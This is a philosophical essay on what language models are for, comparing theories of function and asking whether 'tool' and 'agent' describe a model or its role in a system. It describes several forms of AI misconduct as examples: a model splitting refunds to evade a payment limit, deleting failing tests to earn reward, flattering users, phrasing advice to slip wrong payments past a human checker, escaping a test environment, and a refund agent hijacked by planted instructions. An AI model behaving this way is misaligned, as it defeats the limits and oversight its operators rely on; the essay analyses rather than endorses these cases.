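#### An agent that deletes the wrong file

A user asks an agent to delete last year's draft of a report, and the agent deletes this year's. The command line has run the command correctly, and the network may well produce the right file name in almost all other runs.

We can still explain what happened. Perhaps the scaffold shortened a long conversation and dropped the sentence that said which folder to look in, and the network produced the most likely file name given what remained. If we put the sentence back and the agent deletes the right file, we have found a cause. We may decide that the network didn't malfunction. Conley discusses a stomach that stops digesting during hard exercise. It isn't malfunctioning, because we expect a stomach to digest only under certain conditions, and rest is one of them. Similarly, we might expect a network to name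 the right file only if its input contains enough information to identify it.

None of this makes this year's draft the *wrong* file. If the user had asked the agent to delete this year's draft, the same command would have been a success. The user's request sets the standard for success, and an analysis of how the parts work together can't replace it. Millikan writes that Cummins systems "cannot be said to fail or malfunction as such". She adds that a washing machine's circuit diagram shows how the designers meant the machine to work, which may not be how it actually works. Likewise, a flow chart in an agent's documentation may not show how the agent actually works.

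Parts that catch mistakes raise the same problem. Conley observes that a part can have the function of detecting errors only if something else can go wrong. We don't need a standard to explain how a reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank changes which payments go through, but we need the bank's rules to say that it blocks *forbidden* payments.

Standards can come from users, builders and training histories, and they may conflict. So when a developer reports that a model malfunctioned, it is reasonable to ask which standard the developer means.

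### Does the function depend on who is asking?

The NMDA receptor is a protein on nerve cells. When it receives a chemical signal while the cell is already active, it lets calcium into the cell. Neuroscientists think this helps strengthen connections between cells, and so helps animals remember their way around. Researchers have also given the receptor a role in explanations of drug addiction, chronic pain and Alzheimer's disease.

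Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, uses this example to defend perspectivalism. On this view, the world contains causes and effects but no purposes. We find functions in it by picking something to explain, such as spatial memory or chronic pain, and working down to the parts that matter for it. Functional description therefore depends on "decisions by an observer about what matters". In his earlier paper, Craver tightened Cummins's account by asking how the parts of a mechanism fit together. He now emphasises that we can't say where a mechanism begins and ends until we have picked something for it to do. For example, the mechanism that opens the receptor has parts on both sides of the cell membrane.

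Craver would not limit the word "function" to effects that are good for the organism, because researchers who want to stop cancer need to describe the functions that help to produce it. An oncogene, for example, is a gene that can help to cause cancer, and calling it an oncogene describes it by its function in producing the disease. The gene presumably survived in spite of that function. The hijacked agent is similar, since a security engineer also studies a process in order to prevent it.

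Perspectivalism may have wider consequences than Craver wants. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that if functions depend on a perspective, then so do the levels into which we sort mechanisms. Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells affect one another through electric fields. Its mechanism cuts across the more familiar mechanism of synaptic signalling, so the two don't fit into a single set of levels.

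Something similar can happen with software. The mechanism by which the attacker gets paid includes the network, the payment program and a message written by an outsider, but leaves out much of the rest of the product. It doesn't match the natural picture of weights inside a scaffold, the scaffold inside a product and the product inside a company. If Dewhurst and Isaac are right, we shouldn't assume that the boxes in a company's architecture diagram are the right parts for every explanation.

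#### What the analyst doesn't get to decide

Once we have chosen the system and the capacity, and specified the inputs and background conditions as Millikan requires, whether a part contributes to that capacity is no longer up to us. Craver agrees that whether the system does what we want to explain, and whether a given part makes a difference to it, are empirical questions.

He proposes a test that works in both directions. Interfering with the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and starting or stopping the behaviour of the whole should change the activity of the part. The program that backs up old photographs on the shop's server fails both halves. Switching it off doesn't affect any refunds, and it runs the same whether or not the agent is paying one.

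Neuroscientists use more specific tests to decide whether a chemical is a neurotransmitter, a substance that carries signals between nerve cells. They check, among other things, that the sending cell contains and releases it, that applying it from outside has the same effect on the receiving cell as its release does, and that drugs known to block its receptors stop the effect. None of these tests concerns how the chemical came to be there.

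We can run some of these tests with a language model. If a person types the network's output into the parser by hand and the customer gets the same refund, the text was enough to produce the refund, no matter where the text came from. If a filter removes payment requests from the output and the refunds stop, the refunds depended on those requests.

We can also replace the network. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent 100 times in each of four arrangements and counts the payments to the attacker. The numbers are again invented:

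| | No hidden instructions | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 40 |
| Network B | 0 | 5 |

Using network A instead of B leads to 35 more payments to the attacker when hidden instructions are present, and makes no difference when they are absent. The attacker and the shop's security engineer want opposite outcomes, but they would count the same payments.

The figure of 35 depends on which network we use as the replacement. If a third network also paid the attacker 40 times, the difference would be zero, even though both networks would be selecting the payments. A backup can also hide a network's contribution. If a reviewer catches a worse network's mistakes, swapping that network in may do no visible damage, so we would also have to disable the reviewer to see the difference.

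The result for one system may also not hold in another. Li and colleagues' comparison of Claude and GPT showed that the effect of replacing a network depends on the scaffold. But this dependence is a fact about the systems, whatever anyone's point of view.

People can still choose to explain whichever of a system's capacities suits them. A company might say its product answers customers and call the network an adviser. But if the product also pays refunds without anyone's approval, the network selects payments too, however the company describes it. Anyone else can ask how the refunds get paid and test the answer.

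The account's dependence on a question isn't a serious obstacle to using it for language models, as long as people state the question. Its permissiveness is a serious obstacle only if calling something a function is meant to imply approval. The malfunction objection does limit the account. It can help us find out why an agent deleted a file and what would have prevented the deletion, but even with Conley's repair, we need another basis for claiming that the agent should have left the file alone.

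## Do training and builders' intentions settle what a model is for?

If analyzing an agent's parts can't show that it should have left a file alone, the standard has to come from somewhere else. It might come from the history that produced the model, or from the intentions of the people who built it or use it. Either source might also give a file of weights a function that it keeps wherever it goes, unlike a system function, which depends on the surrounding system. A heart in a jar pumps nothing, yet it seems natural to say that it is still *for* pumping. Perhaps a language model is likewise for something, whatever scaffold surrounds it.

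### Functions that come from history

Millikan defines proper functions by their history. Roughly, an item has a *direct* proper function $F$ if it is a copy of earlier items that did $F$ partly because of properties it shares with them, and if it exists partly because they did $F$. For example, circulating blood is a proper function of today's hearts because earlier hearts circulated blood, which helped to spread the genes for hearts.

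An item gets a *derived* proper function from whatever produced it. If the producer has the function of getting $F$ done, and normally does so by making things of this kind, then $F$ is the product's function too. Millikan holds that people's intentions have proper functions that match their content. So if an inventor makes the first corkscrew in order to pull corks, pulling corks is its derived function, even though there were no earlier corkscrews to copy. A corkscrew mistakenly made with a straight wire is still for pulling corks.

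Training looks a little like natural selection, because it repeatedly changes the weights in ways that reduce the penalty. But it doesn't breed a population of networks and copy the best ones, so Millikan's account of copying fits it rather badly. Philosophers who apply this approach to AI still count feedback-based learning as a source of functions, too, according to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). Etiological functions are those that depend on causal history. Derived functions are easier to apply. If developers run a training program to get a network that does $F$, $F$ is the network's derived function.

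$F$ is harder to identify. Pretraining suggests predicting tokens, training on human rankings suggests pleasing the people who rank, and training on practical jobs suggests completing tasks. A recent model may have gone through all three kinds of training. Millikan's definition allows an item to have more than one proper function, so we could accept all three functions, but they can conflict.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. They prefer the correct answer in 80 pairs, and in the other 20 they prefer a wrong answer because it sounds more confident. Training makes the preferred answer more probable in all 100 cases, including the 20 where it is wrong. Pleasing the raters therefore helps to explain every change to the weights. Being correct helps to explain 80 of them, because in those cases it was what pleased the raters.

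If we look only at what the training rewarded, "pleasing raters" describes the function better. But the developers presumably collected the rankings because they wanted correct answers. In that case, giving correct answers is the model's derived function, and a fifth of the training worked against it. The same history supports both descriptions, so we have to decide whether the developers' aim or the actual feedback matters more.

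Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), argue that training on preferences gives models functions that concern the world, not only text. This seems right for the 80 cases, where facts about the world helped to determine which answer won. They also argue that pretraining alone may give models such functions in limited domains. Suppose the training text contains records of thousands of chess games. A network that tracks where the pieces are will predict the next move better than one that doesn't, so training on prediction may favour internal states that track the board. Saying that the network's function is to predict tokens may then leave out some of what training selected, even if the network has only been pretrained.

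### Identical copies with different histories

Millikan asks us to imagine that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps blood, but on her account pumping isn't its proper function, because the heart has the wrong history. On Cummins's account, the double's heart has the same function as yours.

Millikan accepts this result, though many people find it odd. She means her definition to be like the discovery that water is H₂O, which no story about an imaginary watery liquid could refute, rather than an account of how people use the word "function". She compares the accidental heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold enough to mislead people. She also points out that nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever come about without the right sort of history. In our world, then, a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign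 of its proper functions, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid.

An accidental file of weights is just as far-fetched, but identical files with different histories are common because files are easy to copy. Suppose the online shop downloads a model that its developer trained for conversation. The shop finds that the model sorts tickets well, and for that reason copies it to 40 more servers. Sorting tickets is a direct proper function of these 40 copies. They exist because an earlier copy sorted tickets, and that copy could do so because of the weights they share with it. The developer's copy has the same weights but lacks this function.

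Even the way the shop accesses the model matters. If the shop sends its tickets to a network already running on the developer's server, it doesn't create a new copy. On Millikan's definition, it is hard to see how that network could gain the proper function of sorting tickets, however long it sorts them.

A proper function therefore belongs to a particular copy of the model with a particular history. The copy keeps its proper function when someone moves it from one scaffold to another, whereas its system function may change. But the weights, considered as a mapping from text to probabilities, don't have a proper function, and copies of the same model on two servers may have different ones.

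### What a training objective leaves out

Some people go further and infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It would be a mistake even if predicting tokens were a model's only proper function. The heart makes sounds that doctors learn from, even though making them isn't its proper function.

Millière and Buckner base their positive case on what researchers find inside trained networks. In one experiment they cite, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. So when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it may be using the information that "keys" is plural. The model does predict the next token, but that description leaves out how it does so and what else it could do with the same information.

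Abilities can also be by-products of training. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems, and that nobody can reliably list a model's abilities before training it. Sceptics answer that we can often trace such abilities to the training data afterwards. For example, a model trained on thousands of chess games unsurprisingly produces plausible chess moves. But the model still has the ability even when we can explain where it came from.

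Abilities that arise as by-products of training raise a problem for proper functions. If the training text contained many passages in both French and English, being able to translate reduced the penalty, and training may have selected for it. If the ability was a side effect of others and never reduced the penalty, translating isn't a proper function from training, even though the model translates equally well in both cases. We would have to study the data and the course of training to find out which happened, but a translation agency can find out whether the model translates well just by testing it.

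We can still learn something from the training objective. Millière and Buckner allow that a model's objective and data plausibly limit what it can learn, and that mathematical results show limits on what some designs can compute. Testing can also mislead, because a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A ticket sorter that looks only for the word "money" will pass a test in which refund requests are the only messages containing that word. An engineer who knows how the model was made may suspect this, but would have to test it on different messages or look inside the network to find out.

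### What designers believe and what users do

Perhaps purposes come from people instead, as when someone puts a pointer on a sundial to show the time. Cummins points out in a footnote that even then, the pointer is there at most because the designer believed it would show the time, not because it does. Success comes closest to playing a part when a designer sees a similar thing doing the job in a similar system, concludes that this one will too, and installs it.

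Many models end up in products in roughly this way. An engineer at the shop sees a model sorting mail at another company and installs the same model at the shop. If it handles the shop's tickets very badly, the engineer's belief that it would work still explains why it is there. We learn from this what the engineer wanted, but not what the model can do.

Cummins also says that standard use may give a thing a function. If someone regularly sharpens knives on a certain stone, the stone's function is to sharpen knives, and if a block of wood regularly holds a door open, that is the block's function. Nobody made the stone for sharpening, so its function doesn't depend on design. By the same reasoning, a model could gain the function of sorting tickets from regular use, even if its developer never thought of tickets. Unlike Millikan's definition, this covers the shop that uses a network on someone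 else's server. Cummins doesn't say how much use makes a use standard, though three years of sorting tickets surely counts and one afternoon probably doesn't.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, offer a more detailed account based on *use plans*. A use plan is a series of considered actions, involving one or more objects, that someone carries out to reach a goal. Making coffee, for example, includes filling the pot with water and putting ground coffee in the filter. On their theory, a person is justified in treating $\phi$-ing as the function of an object, relative to a use plan, if the following conditions hold:

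- the person believes that the object can $\phi$, and that this is part of why the plan works;
- the person has evidence that justifies these beliefs; and
- the person has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

Their best example is aspirin. People take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a daily low dose to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in the other. This is a good analogy for language models, because the tablet's chemistry stays the same while the dose and timing change. Similarly, a ticket sorter and a refund agent can run on the same weights with a different prompt, loop and external tools.

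Anthropic's guide to ticket routing is a use plan in this sense, so a shop that follows it has good reason to treat sorting tickets as the model's function. But suppose the shop's customers write in Finnish and the model can't sort Finnish messages. The shop may have been justified but still wrong, since on Cummins's definition the model doesn't have the function of sorting tickets it can't sort. The two accounts don't really disagree here, because Houkes and Vermaas explain why it was reasonable to install the model, while Cummins's account helps explain why the tickets were misrouted.

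Houkes and Vermaas also distinguish effective use from proper use. Use is effective if the plan is a sensible way to reach its goal, and proper if the plan is socially accepted, usually because recognised designers made and communicated it. Opening a paint can with a screwdriver is an effective but not a proper use of the screwdriver.

This distinction helps with the hijacked refund agent. The attacker's plan works, but nobody has given it the standing that the shop's plan has. So we can say that paying honest customers is the proper use of the agent and that paying the attacker isn't, although the same parts do both. The difference lies in social arrangements that we couldn't find by inspecting the software, such as who owns the system, who wrote its documentation and who is responsible for it.

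For general-purpose models, though, social standing may not do much to narrow down what the model is for. Houkes and Vermaas concede that an object with ever more features, such as a mobile phone, may be many things at once or have no clearly defined use at all. A developer that sells one model for sorting text, talking to customers and writing code has approved at least three plans for its use, and probably hopes that customers will invent others. The best account of what the model is for may then be a long and growing list of uses.

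### Lie detectors and flattery

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines history and intentions. $F$ is a paradigm function of an artefact if people have reproduced artefacts of that type partly because those artefacts did $F$, and if someone with control over this one designs it, makes it or intends to use it for $F$. If only one condition holds, $F$ is a marginal function. Driving in nails is a paradigm function of hammers because people want hammers to do this and keep making them because they do.

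An amulet may be intended to protect against the evil eye, but no amulet has ever done so, so this protection can't be why people go on making them. Following Preston, Artiga calls this a *phantom function*. Conversely, a totem pole can strengthen a group's sense of identity even if nobody intends or notices it, and this effect may help explain why the group keeps making totem poles. Sociologists call this a *latent function*.

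Both could occur with language models. A company might sell a chatbot as a lie detector when its verdicts are no better than tossing a coin. Detecting lies would then be a phantom function. Another company might test two versions of a chatbot and find that, after a month, 62% of people who used the first version are still using it, compared with 55% for the second. It might then install the first version everywhere without anyone at the company realising that the whole difference is due to flattery.

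Flattering people is then a latent function of the copies that the company installs. It is probably also a direct proper function on Millikan's definition, since the copies exist partly because an earlier copy flattered people. If the company discovers this, it may be appalled and retrain the model, and users could reasonably complain that the chatbot wasn't *supposed* to flatter them. So a function that comes from history can be as unwelcome as any system function, even though the word "proper" makes it sound respectable.

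Artiga requires control because merely wanting something to have a function isn't enough. Deciding at home that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest doesn't give it a new function. But Artiga understands control very broadly, to include changing some feature of an object, moving it or deliberately leaving it as it is. An attacker who plants instructions in a refund agent's input seems to have this much control, and certainly has the intention. Paying the attacker would then be a marginal function of the agent. We can't avoid this result by appealing to intentions unless we also say whose intentions count, as Houkes and Vermaas do with their idea of social standing.

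Preston accepts both proper functions and system functions. Artiga objects that this multiplies functions unnecessarily, since a hammer being used to drive in a nail would have the function of driving nails twice over. Preston's approach also leaves out phantom functions, such as those of amulets, because amulets have no history of success and contribute no success now. Artiga reports that Preston sees their appeal but gives them up anyway, believing that no account can satisfy every demand.

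Preston's view seems the most useful one for language models because it counts the two functions separately, and in a language model they often differ, whereas in a hammer they are nearly always the same. A model whose developer trained it to hold helpful conversations may be sorting tickets, and we need both facts to understand why it sometimes adds a friendly greeting where the software expects only a label. The view also gives up phantom functions, but we lose little by that. We can still say that a company sells its chatbot to detect lies and that the chatbot can't detect them. A customer learns nothing more from being told that detecting lies is nevertheless its function.

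### Parts that nobody designed

An engineer may know what a whole model is supposed to do, but nobody chose what each part of the network would do. Training produced the parts, and engineers often can't say what each one contributes. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman concludes that the components of such networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those components. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports this argument and tries to answer it.

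Much research on neural networks seems to assume that their components do have functions. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), for example, describes deep networks as "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning mechanisms that we define by their purposes. On this view, to judge whether a network fulfils its purpose, researchers must take it apart and find out what its components contribute. If Hurshman is right, the components' purposes can't come directly from the engineers.

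*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* first defines functions for whole AI systems. A system has a *deployment function* $G$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $G$. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the deployment function of answering them, even if its training had some other objective. A component of the system has the deployment function $F$ if it contributes to $G$ by doing $F$, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

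Roman concrete is the paper's main example. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and theirs lasts unusually well because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

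This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a part can get a purpose only from a belief about that part. But Hurshman could accept the same facts about the concrete and say that the Romans' intentions gave a purpose to the concrete as a whole. The minerals contribute to that purpose by forming plates, which is a causal fact that Cummins's definition already covers. On this description, a component-level deployment function is a part's system function within a system that people want to do something. The disagreement is then partly about whether to call such a function "intention-derived".

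Deployment functions depend on the deployment, so they can change while the weights stay the same. For example, information about grammatical number helps a model choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In a chatbot that drafts letters, carrying this information helps produce grammatical letters, so it is a deployment function of whichever components do it. A ticket sorter that outputs only a label never has to choose a verb form. The same components may help it interpret the customer's message, or they may contribute nothing. We would have to interfere with them in each system to find out.

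The paper claims two advantages for deployment functions over plain system functions. If the whole system is supposed to do something, a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, and one that is supposed to carry information about something but doesn't is misrepresenting it. This account works for occasional failures. If a component normally registers that a customer wants a refund but misses it when the customer is sarcastic, we can say it has failed by the standard of the shop's purpose. The account works less well for a component that has never done its job in any copy of the network, because a component that contributes nothing has no deployment function under the definition.

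The same paper also argues that deployment functions suit researchers' aims better than functions based on history do. People who study the inside of a network usually want to predict or repair failures in the tasks we use it for now, and its past may not matter for this. This is right about many repairs but less convincing about prediction. If training rewarded confident wrong answers in a fifth of comparisons, a researcher who knows this has a good idea where to look for failures, even if everyone now uses the model only to answer factual questions.

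### When the training includes the scaffold

Developers now use post-training to prepare models for work as agents. Some do this by reinforcement learning on tasks with external tools, sometimes inside a particular scaffold. When they do train a model inside a scaffold, the scaffold helps determine the weights. The account so far, in which people add a scaffold to finished weights, is therefore often too simple for recent models.

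In reinforcement learning, the training program has the model attempt a task, scores the result and adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more probable. Suppose the task is to repair a fault in some code, and the model attempts it in an agent loop. When the loop ends, a program runs a set of tests and gives a reward $R$ of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. In a simple version of the method, the change to the weights after one attempt is proportional to

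$$(R - \bar{R}) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, $y_t$ is the token that the model produced at step $t$, and $c_t$ is all the text in its input at that point. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a factor of 0.75, which makes its tokens more probable, and each failed attempt gets a factor of −0.25, which makes its tokens less probable.

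The sum includes only tokens that the model produced. Error messages, file contents and other text from the external tools appear in $c_t$, so they affect what the model learns to do in response. Training in a different scaffold would have given the model different inputs and perhaps different rewards, and therefore different weights.

Training poses a serious challenge to the idea that a model's role comes only from the system around it. If training selected the weights because they produced good actions in an agent loop, then choosing actions in such a loop seems to be their proper function, and sorting tickets would be a use outside that function. Training also leaves dispositions that persist outside the loop. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, models usually began to repair errors without prompting from the scaffold. The experiments don't show how the models came to do this,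 but training on tasks with errors to correct is a likely cause.

The challenge is right about the history and the dispositions. A developer who spent months training a model to work in a loop can't reasonably claim that its ability to act came entirely from the customer. The history also gives us a standard for judging the model. If the developer trained it to repair faults and it never repairs any, it has failed at what the developer made it for, even before a customer installs it.

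Once we know a model's weights, its input and the sampler's settings, knowing its training history doesn't change the probability of any output. If two developers arrived at the same weights, one by training in an agent loop and the other by training on ordinary text, their models would behave identically in every scaffold. Training history is still useful for prediction as evidence about the weights, often very good evidence, because nobody can simply read a model's dispositions off billions of numbers.

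A model's history also doesn't determine what its outputs bring about. Suppose the shop installs a model trained in this way as its ticket sorter, and a customer asks where a parcel is. The model might output a request to look up the order, because training rewarded similar requests. But the sorter has no program for looking up orders. Its software searches the output for a label, finds none and leaves the ticket unsorted, so the only result is a delay.

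How much of the training carries over to another scaffold is something we can measure. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 coding tasks, before and after training it inside one scaffold, and repeats both tests in a second scaffold that played no part in the training. These numbers of completed tasks are invented:

| | Training scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 28 |
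| After training | 70 | 45 |

After the training, the model solved 40 more tasks in the scaffold where it was trained, but only 17 more in the other. The developer has made the model better at coding in both, but more than half of the improvement depends on something the second scaffold lacks, perhaps a particular way of editing files or reporting errors. If the model had also solved 40 more tasks in the second scaffold, we could say that the training had produced a more general ability. The proper function would be the same in both cases, so we need the test to distinguish them.

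The training history may also leave it unclear what the model is supposed to do. Suppose 20 attempts passed the tests, but in 3 of them the model deleted the failing test. The training program rewarded all 20. We can explain all of these rewards by saying that the model passed the tests, but only 17 by saying that it repaired the code. The same problem arose with the raters who preferred confident mistakes. The developer surely wanted repairs, and we can appeal to that intention to call the 3 deletions failures, but the weights changed in response to the rewards.

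The agent that deleted this year's report instead of last year's is a simpler case. If its developer trained it to follow instructions about files, the deletion is a failure by the developer's standard as well as the user's. But even if the developer had trained the model only to write poems, the agent would still have deleted the wrong file, because the user asked it to delete last year's report.

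## Are "tool" and "agent" roles in a system or properties of a model?

An online shop can run its ticket sorter and its refund agent on the same unchanged file of weights. Most people would call the sorter a tool, and the refund agent fits the engineers' definition of an agent. If someone asks which of the two the file is, Cummins's account suggests an answer:

1. "Tool" and "agent" classify a thing by its function.
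2. A thing has a function only relative to an explanation of what some containing system can do.
3. The same weights can be part of many systems and can have different functions in them.
4. So the weights alone are neither a tool nor an agent.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the conclusion, because a model file that nobody has built into a system has no system function. Premise 3 shows why the conclusion matters. A heart in a jar has no system function either, but calling a heart a pump misleads nobody because hearts pump blood in nearly every body that contains one. A model may sort tickets in one system and pay customers in another, so we can't safely describe it by a single default function.

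Premise 3 holds, since companies already sell one model for several jobs. Premise 2 is true of system functions but not of proper functions, which a copy of a model keeps wherever it runs. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who calls every model a tool because people built it for use. But that label doesn't distinguish the ticket sorter from the refund agent, since people built both for use.

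Premise 1 is the doubtful one. A debate about "tool AI" that began before modern language models is largely about whether it is true.

### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

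Karnofsky describes both kinds of program as having two steps. In step 1, the program calculates which action $A$ would maximise some parameter $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A, D)$$

In step 2, a tool displays and explains $A^*$, while an agent carries it out. If step 1 is a separate part of the program, the programmers can choose either version of step 2. For example, the question-answering program Watson gave answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores instead.

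This is almost exactly premise 1. The calculation stays the same, and the label depends on what happens to the result. Karnofsky also applies the label to "the complete software package", including the map display, not just the route-finding code.

Karnofsky goes further and claims that a tool has no motivations, and so no reason to trick its user. This doesn't follow from how step 2 works, because if step 1 contained anything like a motive to trick people, replacing "carry out" with "display" would leave it there. Karnofsky's reason is that the tool version contains no instruction to maximise anything. That seems true of Google Maps, but programmers wrote its instructions, whereas nobody wrote the corresponding part of a language model. A language model's outputs depend on billions of trained numbers, so we can't rule out motives by reading the program.

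Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a tool and an agent would have much more in common on the inside than on the outside. Both would have to predict the results of possible actions, work out what the user wants and find good plans without trying every possible one.

Displaying a plan isn't simple either. If you ask a chess program why you should move a pawn, the full reason may be a tree of billions of move sequences, so a helpful program has to select what to tell you. Once it selects explanations by their predicted effect on you, explaining becomes a kind of action. Yudkowsky cites a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost.

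Yudkowsky admits to having made little progress in saying precisely what we gain when a person approves each plan. The shop's clerk gives us a simple case. The clerk accepted a quarter of the 20 wrong refund recommendations, which led to 5 wrong payments. Now imagine a program that can word each recommendation in five ways, each with an independent 25% chance of convincing the clerk, and that always finds a convincing wording if there is one. The probability that a wrong recommendation gets through is then

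$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

so about 15 wrong payments go through instead of 5. No real program could predict the clerk this well, but even a partial ability to do so would weaken the check.

The program still only advises, so its role hasn't changed, but it now selects its advice on a different basis. People who call a system a tool because they think it is safe to consult are therefore talking about more than its role.

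Yudkowsky also points out that much software acts without first showing a person its plan, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Hardly anyone calls a memory manager an agent, so carrying out the result of a calculation isn't enough to make something an agent.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools won't remain tools for long, because people would rather have the job done than get advice about it. Speed is one reason. Suppose the shop's network takes 2 seconds to judge a refund request and the clerk takes 58 seconds to check the result. Even an infinitely fast network would save only 2 of the 60 seconds, whereas removing the clerk would make the process 30 times faster. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that keeps people in the loop can't compete.

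A tool's role can also change without anyone changing the software. When enough drivers follow the same directions from Google Maps, traffic patterns change, sometimes for the worse. Gwern describes the drivers as "appendages" of the tool. To explain how one driver got home, we would say that Google Maps suggested a route, but to explain why a side street fills up every evening, we would say that it helped to send the cars there.

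This is consistent with the argument that the labels are relative. Removing the clerk changes the system, and the network's role changes with it. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way this could happen. A tool AI that has to find the most efficient plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it is one of the most effective resources its owner has. If the owner accepts the plan, the AI's role changes, even if the AI doesn't want anything.

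Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program that can choose what to compute and which data to learn from will learn better. Some of these choices happen inside a network, as when an attention mechanism gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. But language models do this at every layer, so even a ticket sorter would be acting in this sense, and we couldn't use it to distinguish the sorter from the refund agent.

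Other people hope to get the benefits of advanced AI from parts that aren't agents. In Eric Drexler's AI services model, advanced AI is a range of services instead of a single agent. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated". "Service" is a word for a role, since a service is always provided to someone. But a firm could connect a service that ranks options, one that writes plans and one that carries them out, and the result might be an agent even though none of the three is one.

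*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI, which would help human researchers and could also serve as a guardrail against AI agents. If the shop let its refund agent make a payment only when such a system judged the payment harmless, the guardrail would help determine who gets paid. It would then be part of an agent, though it need not be an agent itself. Whether it could also serve as the planner, the part that selects the agent's next action, depends on what its weights can do.

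### Not every network can be the planner

A part must be able to perform its function. The same weights can therefore have many functions (Premise 3), but not just any function. Similarly, a stone can serve as a hammer, but a sponge is too soft, no matter who uses it.

Imagine two networks that both label 95% of tickets correctly. Used as the planner in the ten-step refund process, one gets each step right 98% of the time and so completes about 82% of requests, as we saw. The other gets each step right 70% of the time and completes only about 3% ($0.70^{10}$), even if the shop calls that system an agent.

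The ability to plan is therefore partly a property of the weights, and a model can have it before anyone installs the model in a system. But a model may work well with one scaffold and not another. In the comparison of Claude and GPT on command-line jobs, which model did better depended on the scaffold.

So the argument shows only that the weights alone don't function as a planner. They may still be able to plan, but that ability doesn't let us sort models into tools and agents, because a model that can plan can usually advise and classify too. Gwern makes a similar point about whole systems, noting that an agent can do a tool's job by communicating and taking no other action.

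A developer who describes a model as non-agentic may mean that the model would do badly as a planner, or just that the developer doesn't use it as one. We could investigate the first claim by putting the model in an agent loop. The second is about the developer's product, so we can't infer from it what another company could do with the same weights.

### Pursuing a goal when something gets in the way

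A clerk hired to file letters might secretly be scheming to take over the department. The scheming isn't part of her role, and it would be odd to say that she isn't an agent because her job is simple. People who worry about AI agents may likewise be thinking of dispositions, such as persistence in pursuing a goal, rather than functions.

Two networks can both serve as the planner and still differ in this respect. Suppose the shop's payment program rejects a refund because it exceeds a limit. One network's next output reports the problem to the customer and the staff, while the other network's output splits the refund into two smaller payments to get around the limit. Many people would say the second is more of an agent, or at least a more worrying one.

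*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't make models docile just by wishing it, and that training models to be more effective also makes them more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

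A scaffold must have given these models some means of acting, but presumably no programmer wrote the workarounds into it. This is some evidence that the tendency came from the weights. But we can't infer from an isolated incident how often a model does such things, or whether it would do them in a different system.

Philosophers who define agency often combine what comes from the weights with what comes from the scaffold. Millière and Buckner describe two such proposals. In one, Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many AI agents arguably meet this standard, especially those trained on human preferences or given memory. Such training changes the weights, while the memory is usually part of the scaffold.

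Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy because they need prompts, and low on efficacy because they can't directly affect the physical world, but they show some goal-directedness. An engineer could raise the first two scores without retraining the model, by adding a timer that prompts it every morning and a connection to a robot. Goal-directedness seems the dimension most likely to depend on the model's weights.

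#### Are the dispositions stable enough?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They think there is good evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. They also suggest that questions about representation apply first to the model, and questions about action first to the chatbot built on it.

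Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Coding agents are the best candidates so far, because they break a task into smaller goals, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein have doubts, because the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training, system prompts and instructions instead of one coherent set of desires.

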